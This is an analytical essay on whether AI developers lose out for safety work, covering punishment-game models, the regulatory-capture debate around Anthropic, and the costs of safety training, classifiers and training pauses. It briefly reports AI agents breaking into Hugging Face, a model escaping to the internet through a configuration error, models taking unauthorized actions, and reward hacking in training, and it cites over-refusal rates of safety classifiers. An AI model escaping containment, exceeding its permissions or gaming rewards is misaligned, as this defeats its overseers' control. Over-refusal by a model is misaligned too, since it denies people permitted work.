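Antisocial punishment costs the punisher money and damages a project the punisher benefits from, so one might expect people to learn to stop. Researchers have tested this with evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new.

Most early models allowed only contributors to punish, and only free-riders to be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed both restrictions in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. Their players can contribute, free-ride or stay out of the project as "loners", who receive a small fixed income. Each player also chooses whether to punish each of the three types, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible strategies.

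Without punishment, the population cycles from contributors to free-riders to loners and back. Free-riders do better than contributors, so they spread. Once almost everyone free-rides, the project pays nothing, and loners do better with their fixed income. Among loners, a few contributors who find each other earn more than the fixed income, so others start to copy them. If only contributors can punish, they can keep free-riders out, and the cycle stops with contributors in the majority. If everybody can punish, loners can likewise keep contributors out by punishing them until they earn too little for anyone to copy.

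Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations of costs and benefits:

| Who can punish | Share of contributors |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Contributors only, and only free-riders suffer | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

Punishing contributors became about as common as punishing free-riders. Contributors did well only when the project was very productive and punishment did little damage. Rand and Nowak conclude that people mostly use punishment to protect themselves against competitors, whether they contribute or free-ride.

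Rand and Nowak also ran small experiments online. People who chose the loner's income when it was available gave less when they had to take part, and they punished high contributors more. This fits Rand and Nowak's model, although they say other explanations are possible.

The loner has no clear equivalent among AI developers, because a company that stays out of a shared testing scheme is still exposed to a disaster that affects everyone. Rand and Nowak's version without loners is therefore closer to the problem of catastrophic risk. Its result is worse for contributors, because free-riders who punish contributors are always the most common type.

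Other models give more hopeful results. Antisocial punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, so players who dislike contributors would rather leave it to others. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), Szolnoki and Perc argue that this reluctance allows contributors to use punishment effectively again. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) reaches a related result through a different mechanism. Some free-riders survive alongside the contributors, and by competing with other free-riders and with antisocial players they keep both from taking over. Bryson and colleagues describe models in which groups compete with each other. In these models, antisocial punishment never left the punisher better off unless it brought some other gain, which the researchers think is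 probably status.

These models give different results because they use different assumptions about who meets whom and what else a punisher can gain. No one has measured their parameters in an industry. They show that hostility to contributors can last under some conditions, and that this hostility is much easier to explain when the punisher gets a lasting benefit.

### Sanctions that hit the wrong target

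Researchers have used newer models to study how much harm badly aimed sanctions do. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025), sanctions become stronger as free-riding spreads, and a number η describes how they are aimed. Free-riders lose and cooperators receive compensation when η is positive, but both groups lose when it is negative.

In one example, a cooperator who meets a free-rider earns 0.6, and two free-riders who meet earn nothing. Sanctions at full strength change the cooperator's earnings to 0.6 + 2η, where η describes how well the sanctions are aimed. If the aim is slightly off, at η = −0.2, the cooperator still earns 0.2 and the population settles with half its members cooperating. At η = −0.8, the cooperator earns −1, which is worse than free-riding, and cooperation disappears. At η = −0.4, the outcome depends on how many people cooperated at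 the start.

Cooperation can therefore survive some misdirected punishment, but the dilemma in this example is mild, because a cooperator who meets a free-rider still gains something. If the cooperator instead loses 0.6, as in a prisoner's dilemma, sanctions must be aimed clearly at free-riders. Even at η = 0.2, where sanctions favour cooperators a little, a population of free-riders keeps free-riding. The short AI race that Han and colleagues modelled is also a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation there can survive less misdirected punishment.

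Institutions sometimes punish the wrong people too. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders and others do so to reward cooperators. It then adds an outside institution, such as a state. If the institution punishes these cooperators, cooperation falls and people are worse off on average. Institutional punishment works consistently only when it targets free-riders directly.

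*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a public that tolerates politicians who break democratic norms but penalises those who confront them. Defenders of the norms would win a direct contest with the norm-breakers, but with such a public in the population, norm-breaking can keep returning or the defenders can disappear. Topaz acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the people who excuse norm-breaking also resent confrontation. The model is about politics, but a similar pattern could arise if customers or officials tolerated a careless developer and penalised the competitor that complained about it.

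### From students to companies

Barclay has applied the findings to workplaces and boardrooms, according to the University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018). The underlying experiment used small groups of individuals playing for money, and companies differ from such players in several ways.

Of the conditions in the experiments, rivalry applies most clearly to AI developers. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, who choose between them much as the observer chose between Pleasant and Barclay's players. Outsiders can also compare the safety frameworks and test results that developers publish. A company with weaker safeguards may then have to explain why, and it can respond by improving them or by belittling its competitor's. The experiments give conflicting evidence about American developers. Students in Boston punished contributors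 less than students in any other city did, but no observer was choosing between them.

However, nobody can count a developer's contribution to safety the way players in the game can count the tokens each of the others gave. Rivals may also honestly believe that a safety measure is useless or meant mainly for publicity, so an attack on it may be a disagreement about its value rather than punishment for contributing more.

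A company that damages a competitor may win its customers, whereas a player who punishes a contributor in the basic game never receives the tokens that the target loses. The profit motive therefore gives companies a reason to attack any strong competitor, whether or not it is careful. But it also gives managers who answer to shareholders a reason not to spend money on attacks motivated only by resentment.

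It is uncertain how much raising the cost of antisocial punishment deters it. Sylwester and colleagues report that in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, it vanished when it cost the punisher as much as the target. Egas and Riedl, who recruited Dutch speakers around the world, found that it made up 28% of all punishment when punishing was cheap, and still 13% when it cost the punisher three times what the target lost. Some people will evidently pay more to harm a contributor than the contributor loses. A company usually needs several people to agree before it spends money, which should prevent some of this behaviour, although a founder with firm control could still act on a grudge.

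Law probably restrains companies more than it restrains players in experiments. A company that spreads falsehoods about a competitor or organises a boycott with others may end up in court. Herrmann et al. found less antisocial punishment where the rule of law was strong, which is consistent with this, though their subjects were students who faced no legal risk in the game. Most of the players were also anonymous, whereas a company that attacks openly can expect a response and may look bad itself. For this reason, Pleasant and Barclay expect people in real competitive settings to punish contributors in subtle or indirect ways. That is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because an absence of open attacks would be only weak evidence against it.

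Ten rounds in a laboratory also take far less time than the years over which developers deal with each other, hire each other's staff and negotiate common standards. A long relationship gives developers a reason not to attack rivals whose help they will need later, but it also gives quarrels more time to build up. The experiments described here can't show which effect is stronger.

To count as the same behaviour, a company would have to harm, at some loss to itself, a competitor that had done at least as much for safety, and do so because of the competitor's safety work. Suppose that Alder, the developer that held back a model for a month of testing, has a rival, Birch, that sells at a loss to win Alder's customers. Birch would have done the same if Alder had skipped the tests, so this is ordinary competition, even though it harms a more careful company. Now suppose that customers start asking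 Birch why it doesn't run such tests, and Birch pays for a campaign that dismisses Alder's tests as a publicity stunt. That resembles what Pleasant and Barclay observed. It would count even if Birch hoped to profit from the campaign, since the players they observed also stood to gain.

The most useful evidence would be a comparison between Birch's targets. If Birch attacked Alder but not an equally successful company that did no extra testing, Alder's safety work would be a likely reason. It would be more likely still if the attacks began when Alder announced the tests and stopped when it dropped them. Even then, Birch might sincerely think the tests were worthless, and outsiders would probably need its internal messages to find out.

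## The view that safety pays, and the view that something else is penalised

The race models and the punishment experiments both assume that a careful developer or player gives something up for the benefit of others. Anthropic's leaders argue safety work also helps a company to sell, hire and influence its rivals. Several of the company's critics dispute that safety is penalised for a different reason, saying that Anthropic gets into trouble over its lobbying, politics and warnings, and that its safety work has little to do with it.

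### The race to the top

Amodei's theory is that one careful and successful company can make the whole industry safer. The company publishes its safety methods for others to use, and its practices attract staff and customers, so rivals adopt similar practices to try to win them back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the pressure to improve safety strongly counteracts it. The theory relies on several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions.

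Business customers want software that behaves predictably. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were companies that cared a lot about the model not making facts up or doing anything unexpected. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) reports that he described "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want. He also argued that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, since the developer of an app funded by advertising has a reason to make it addictive. If he is right about business buyers, careful developers should do best where mistakes are expensive, and customers should pay more for the safer of two equally capable models.

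Kahn found some support for this. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. But Kahn concluded that businesses were choosing Claude largely because it did tasks such as coding better than rival models, which were considerably cheaper. It is unclear how much anyone was paying for safety itself.

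Accidents should also bring a careless developer lawsuits and lost trust, so an incident should hurt the company responsible more than its competitors. Lawsuits only have this effect if victims can show who harmed them, which Askell and colleagues doubted for diffuse harms. Authors could show this in their class action over pirated books, which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. Kahn writes that a defeat in court might have bankrupted the company. But that case concerned copyright, and the authors could point to their own books.

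The public may lose trust in a developer that is candid about AI's dangers, even if it has never had a serious accident. Fortune (2026) compares Anthropic with the airlines, which stopped describing themselves as safe because the word made people think of the danger. Amodei's warnings won over engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, but the article argues that talking about a danger can make people distrust the company that talks about it.

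The argument about staff is more promising. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. If responsible practices attract staff, careful developers should be able to hire and keep researchers without matching the highest pay offers, and should lose people when they weaken a commitment. Researchers can also judge safeguards that customers never see, so the labour market might reward measures that protect third parties. But it will probably reward the measures that researchers talk about, which may not be the ones that work best.

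Some safety methods also make a model more useful. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and Kahn partly credits this for Claude's resistance to misuse. If such a method earns back its cost, its safety tax should be close to zero or even negative, and rivals should adopt it without pressure. By contrast, Amodei said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, that safety research into the inner workings of models had no commercial value for about the first four years.

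Anthropic's founders also argue that safety research needs commercial success. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that the main bottleneck in safety research was access to the most advanced models for experiments. Building such models costs billions of dollars. Vox remarked that this reasoning could seem "more than a little self-serving". Outsiders could test it by checking whether companies with the most advanced models produce more of the useful safety research than universities and non-profits do.

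Finally, the view that safety pays holds that rivals copy what works. Amodei's favourite example is Anthropic's safety framework of 2023, and he told the Council that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI took about three months, but Google DeepMind took about eight and Meta about seventeen. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, suggests that large developers under similar regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar frameworks independently. Copying would be easier to establish if a rival adopted a practice soon after customers or recruits had started asking for it.

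If rivals do copy a careful company's safety practices, those practices stop being a selling point once every rival has matched them. A successful race to the top would therefore make the industry safer but leave its leader roughly level with everyone else. The leader would profit from safety mainly in the months before the others caught up.

### Whether safety pays only where the buyer bears the harm

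Customers pay for safety to avoid blame as well as harm to themselves, so the market for safety extends somewhat beyond the harm they suffer directly. According to Kahn, many business customers feel that Claude is harder to push into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. If someone tricked a bank's chatbot into giving weapons advice, news headlines would name the bank even though it was not the victim.

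Some safety measures are unlikely to increase sales, however. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so no customer would have noticed better controls on it. Slowing down training doesn't improve the model that a customer is using today. Recruits may still value such measures, and courts or regulators may punish developers that don't take them.

Amodei's own statements support this limit. According to Fortune (2026), he said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder. He told the Council that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that this had "real commercial consequences". These stories of sacrifice flatter the company, so they are weak evidence of how much it lost, but they are still hard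 to reconcile with the claim that safety always pays.

Amodei, the best-known advocate of the race to the top, argued in September 2026 that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage. He seems to think that the race to the top works for reliability and visible safeguards, but that slowing down requires an agreement or a law.

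### The charge of regulatory capture

Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes the best-known version of the opposing view. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

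The charge rests on a serious argument. Many costs of regulation are the same for companies of any size. A compulsory safety test that costs $2 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $10 million. A large developer that already runs such tests would spend almost nothing extra to comply, and the rule might drive out some of its competitors. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, even if the rule does little for safety.

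The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects the charge to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation they are subject to. It also cites President Trump, who asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. If Stigler's theory fits AI, the people who attack Anthropic are defending competition rather than punishing anyone for contributing to a public good.

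Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, because chief executives who do so are "advocating for themselves", according to TechSpot. Gizmodo reports that he also told listeners to ask what the purpose of the "doomer" story was. In a post on X in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open models, which anyone can download and run.

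All three had interests of their own. Sacks is a venture investor, Nvidia opposed the limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic supports, and Meta had built its AI strategy on open models. But having an interest doesn't make an argument wrong, for them or for Amodei, so it is better to look at the rules Anthropic has asked for.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so a typical start-up that builds products on other companies' models would not have to pay for it. The government could block the release of any model that failed, including Anthropic's. Both features count against the simple version of the charge of regulatory capture, as does Jack Clark's reply to Sacks. Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that talking to start-ups had changed the company's views and shown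 it the importance of a single federal standard, according to Gizmodo.

LeCun's objection is harder to answer. Amodei wants regulators to be able to reverse a release as well as block it, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A large open model would therefore face a much stricter test before release than a closed one. Safety may be a good reason for that, but it would also help companies such as Anthropic that sell access to closed models.

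Amodei's later proposal to limit the speed of AI development is more open to suspicion than his proposal for testing. A limit that applies to everyone tends to keep developers in their current order, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. But a leader that accepts a speed limit gives up the chance to extend its lead.

### Hype, politics and dictating terms

Another charge is that warnings about danger are advertising, since a model that could bring down a power grid would seem impressive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that Amodei's September essay could be read as a "marketing ploy" before Anthropic's initial public offering, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Huang told Washington in July 2026 not to fall for "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

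Outsiders can partly check for exaggeration by comparing forecasts with events. Amodei told the Council in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That December, Kahn reported that Claude drafted about 90% of Anthropic's own code, with human developers checking and editing it. The forecast was roughly right for one AI company but too early for the world as a whole. It also concerned capability, so it is weak evidence of whether his warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

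Sacks has called Anthropic's people "Trump haters", and this charge also has some basis. Kahn reports that before the 2024 election Amodei compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris, and that Anthropic dropped two law firms that had made settlements with Trump. An administration could resent this even if the company did no safety work. But the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year, $200 million contract in July 2025, so partisan dislike alone had not kept the company out of government work by then.

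Anthropic's critics in its dispute with the Pentagon accuse it of dictating terms to an elected government. The best argument for the Pentagon's side is that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military uses to allow, because that decision belongs to people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they can't remove the head of a software company. The armed forces also can't base plans on a tool that its maker may withhold.

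The usual reply to this charge is that a supplier may refuse to sell on certain terms, and the government may buy elsewhere. Amodei proposes a law that would subject fully autonomous weapons to oversight by courts, legislators and senior officials, which would leave the decision with public institutions. Until such a law exists, the company's own limits are one of the few safeguards. The charge also differs from the complaint about Amodei's politics, because a limit on dangerous uses is a safety measure. An official who punishes a company for refusing to drop the limit is penalising safety investment, even if the official sincerely believes that the decision belongs to someone else.

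### Whether advocacy can be separated from safety spending

A company can invest in safety or lobby for rules without doing both. It can also ask for rules in general while resisting particular ones. OpenAI has called for regulation, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that no government yet requires.

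Developers' motives for seeking safety rules are much harder to separate. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, a rule forcing both developers to be careful would raise the careful developer's earnings from 0.6 to 51 per round and lower its careless rival's from 61 to 51. That looks like regulatory capture, but a developer that cared only about safety would ask for the same rule, and so would one that only wanted to stop losing money for being careful.

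That a company would profit from a rule is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. It is more informative to see whether the company supports rules that go beyond what it already does, and whether it still supports them when they would hurt its own sales. The critics' motives can be tested by comparing their targets, as in the example of Birch and Alder, and each objection calls for a different comparison:

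| Objection | Whom a consistent critic would also attack | Whom a consistent critic would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for rules that burden small rivals | A careless developer that wants the same rules | A careful developer that doesn't lobby |
| Partisan politics | A company with the same politics and no safety programme | A careful developer on good terms with the government |
| Exaggerating danger | A company that boasts of frightening capabilities but tests little | A careful developer that tests quietly |
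| Dictating terms to the government | A supplier that restricts military use for commercial reasons | A careful developer that accepts the government's terms |

The test works least well for the last objection, because accepting the government's terms may require a developer to give up a safety measure. The best way to test the accusation of regulatory capture would be to compare Anthropic with a careless developer that lobbies as hard, but such a company may not exist, since few firms campaign for rules they would struggle to meet.

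## What safety measures cost a developer

The race models and the argument over whether safety benefits a developer both depend on how much a careful developer gives up. A developer that gives up only a fraction of one percent is very unlikely to lose a race because of it. Developers and researchers have published figures on how much safety measures weaken models, what safeguards cost to run and how much time is lost to pauses, but much less on staff and budgets.

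### Weaker models

Training a model to be safe can make it worse at other things, and researchers call this loss a safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on reasoning problems. A model that scores 60% before safety training and 55% afterwards has a tax of 5 points, and one that scores the same or better has none. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes, so its definition assumes that there is always a loss.

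Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They further trained a freely available model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. They did this with two datasets: DirectRefusal, which contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning about each question. They tested the model on mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

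| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, but nearly a third of the model's answers were still harmful. Part of the lost accuracy came from undoing damage done by the reasoning training, which had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

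The drop in scores varied a lot between models. On the science test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain, but it became only a little safer, with harmful answers falling from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points after the same training and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning.

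Later work gives this idea some support. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples, with some steering towards refusal. On a very small model, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement-learning method (training that rewards good answers), with similar reasoning ability and much less training time. *SAVeR$^2$* selects training examples of moderate difficulty, rewards the model for answers that a program can check, and claims to improve safety without reducing general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other methods, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off. This is hard to reconcile with the result for DirectRefusal, which had the shortest reasoning and did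 the most damage, so length alone can't explain the tax.

None of these experiments shows how much capability OpenAI or Anthropic loses through safety training. The models are small, and Huang and colleagues added safety in one crude step at the end, which took about 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. The 31-point loss is best read as the result of doing safety training badly. A large developer can mix safety examples with other training and repair whatever gets worse. OpenAI describes Astra as both much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and its most aligned model to date. This rules out a loss large enough to cancel a generation's progress, but detecting a smaller one would require comparing Astra with a version that had skipped the safety training.

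### Running safeguards

Anthropic has published unusually exact figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are programs that check conversations with Claude and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the improved 2025 version with its successor:

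| | 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the later version, the cost of the 2025 version "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Most of the later version's savings come from checking conversations in two stages. A detector that needs very little computing reads signals Claude already produces as it writes, and only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that needs more. The later version needs a fortieth of the computing that the paper reports for a single classifier reading every conversation in full.

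The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the later version's refusal rate comes from a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the 1% was calculated for the traffic of an older model, Opus 4.0. All the figures come from Anthropic. Still, the fall from 24% to 1% is too large for these differences to explain.

Anthropic's accounts help convert these percentages into dollars. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. If all of this computing had gone on answering customers, and the classifiers had covered every answer, the 2025 version would have added $2.1 billion to Anthropic's costs, or 13% of revenue, and the later version $90 million, or about 0.5%. The real sums must be lower,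 because much of the computing goes on training.

Some customers are wrongly refused far more often than average refusal rates suggest. In tests of the 2025 system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports wrongful refusals for 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of expert ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce them by using more computing power. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside study, asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while Haiku 4.5 refused none of them and none of the toxins either. A biologist who is refused at Sonnet's rate has good reason to try a competitor, even if almost no other customers notice the safeguards.

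Turning customers away may cost more than filtering their requests. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Including that quarter, the revenue from these customers comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of this is a cost of safety, since the rules include ordinary commercial terms. Anthropic also keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it gives up only their future business.

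### Pauses and delays

Meta delayed its Muse model in 2026, but the best-documented delays are at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these involve reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
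| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks after incidents disclosed in July |
| Anthropic | Initial training of a new frontier model | More than a month |

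OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the August pause did not cover all research or all training, and that it did not cover any product customers were using. The pause did contribute to the late release of Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model and was expanding its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the announcement, though some of the testing would have happened anyway.

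OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that training resumed 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. A model that is held back earns no revenue, but much of the work on it can go into its successor. By late October, thezvi was already waiting for version 6.2.

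Anthropic's delays began before any of the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using. A company interested only in profit would also have paid for some of this work, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a poor product.

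The longest stoppage in the table, the month's delay to a new frontier model, was meant to protect the model's weights and Anthropic's other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Preventing such theft serves the company's interests as well as the public's. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, before it announced November's six-week postponement, and warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is poor evidence of how large the loss was.

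During a pause, a developer may be able to use its computers for other research or to serve customers. If it can't, it may still have to pay for them. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $269 billion over the coming years, and it owes most of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. OpenAI therefore lost less ground to its closest competitor than its two-week pause suggests.

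### Staff and budgets

From early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the transfer alongside the pauses that followed the July incidents, but the engineers had moved months earlier. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that the transfer came around the time Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public.

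If the engineers spent three months on this work, it took about 38 person-years, or roughly 0.7% of a year's work for the whole company, which had about 5,300 staff by the end of September. This estimate leaves out the researchers who also moved to this work, whose number Anthropic did not give, and any sales lost because new features came late. Those sales may have been worth more than the engineers' time.

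Outsiders cannot calculate a safety budget from such details. OpenAI gave no cost for its new security measures in August. The spending figures that The Indian Express reports from Anthropic's prospectus do not separate safety from other work. Separating the two would be hard, because the 150 engineers worked partly on reliability, which customers pay for. Calculating a total from OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring would require knowing how much computing the company monitors.

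Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate what safety costs them. A large sacrifice impresses recruits and the public, but investors may prefer a small one. thezvi, who is broadly sympathetic to safety spending, thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in its prospectus. Outside reviewers have so far mainly checked whether safeguards work. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. An auditor would find it even harder to check what the repairs cost.

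### What a delay takes from a lead

A top model's lead can be very short. Sixteen days after Astra's release, three sources said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a month later thezvi judged that Anthropic again had "the clearly best offering".

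Suppose that Astra was the best model from its release until Opus 5.5 appeared, which gives it a lead of 19 days. If OpenAI had released it two weeks earlier and Anthropic had kept to the same date, Astra would have led for 33 days. The delay then cost OpenAI 14 of 33 days, or 42% of its possible time in front. In general, a delay of *d* days before a lead of *L* days costs a share of *d*/(*L* + *d*):

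| Delay | Lead of 19 days | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42% | 7% |
| 27 days | 59% | 13% |

The 19-day lead is a single observation, and one blogger's judgement is a rough way to decide who leads. A larger weakness is that the estimate assumes Anthropic would have kept to the same date if Astra had launched earlier. If Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in response to Astra and had the model ready, it would have responded earlier too. OpenAI would still have led for about 19 days, and the delay would have lost it only two weeks of sales from the new model. The pause may therefore have removed anything from none to two-fifths of OpenAI's lead, depending on Anthropic's plans.

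A pause is also a one-time delay. It may push every later model back by two weeks, but the gap does not grow. The same is true of rebuilding training environments or moving research to more secure systems. However, OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and autumn add up to 25 days, and if each new generation of models brings another incident, pauses will regularly add to the delay.

Safety training has to be repeated for each model, while classifiers, wrongful refusals and monitoring have ongoing costs. In a race, monitoring could become the greatest burden of these because it can delay every new model. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power and has to monitor all the work that goes into a model, a 20% overhead adds about 36 days to six months of work. If only a quarter of the work needs monitoring, the delay is about nine days per model, which exceeds the two-week pause after two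 models. A rival that doesn't monitor gains that time with each model. The developer can avoid the delay by buying more computing power, if more is available, or by making monitoring use less of it, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

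## What customers, investors and staff have rewarded

If safety measures put a developer at a serious disadvantage, it should eventually lose sales, investors or staff. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published its accounts and sold shares to the public. OpenAI, its closest rival, is still private, so its figures are fewer and less reliable.

### Revenue

AI companies often quote a run rate, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company this is far higher than the revenue of the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, whereas thezvi puts its revenue over the previous twelve months at $35 billion. The available run rates are:

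| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion (company statement) | – |
| August 2025 | $5 billion (company statement) | – |
| End of 2025 | – | $20 billion (forecast by its chief executive) |
| October 2026 | $81 billion (prospectus) | $50 billion (unnamed source) |

Anthropic announced its 2025 figures when it raised money that September (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*). Its latest figure comes from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*). OpenAI's figures are less reliable. The $20 billion is a forecast by Sam Altman (Asianet Newsable, *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*). The $50 billion comes from an unnamed person who told Reuters in October 2026 what OpenAI was telling investors (The Paypers,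 *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI was raising money at the time, so it had a reason to present its sales favourably. It projected $70 billion by the end of the year, which would still be less than Anthropic had in October.

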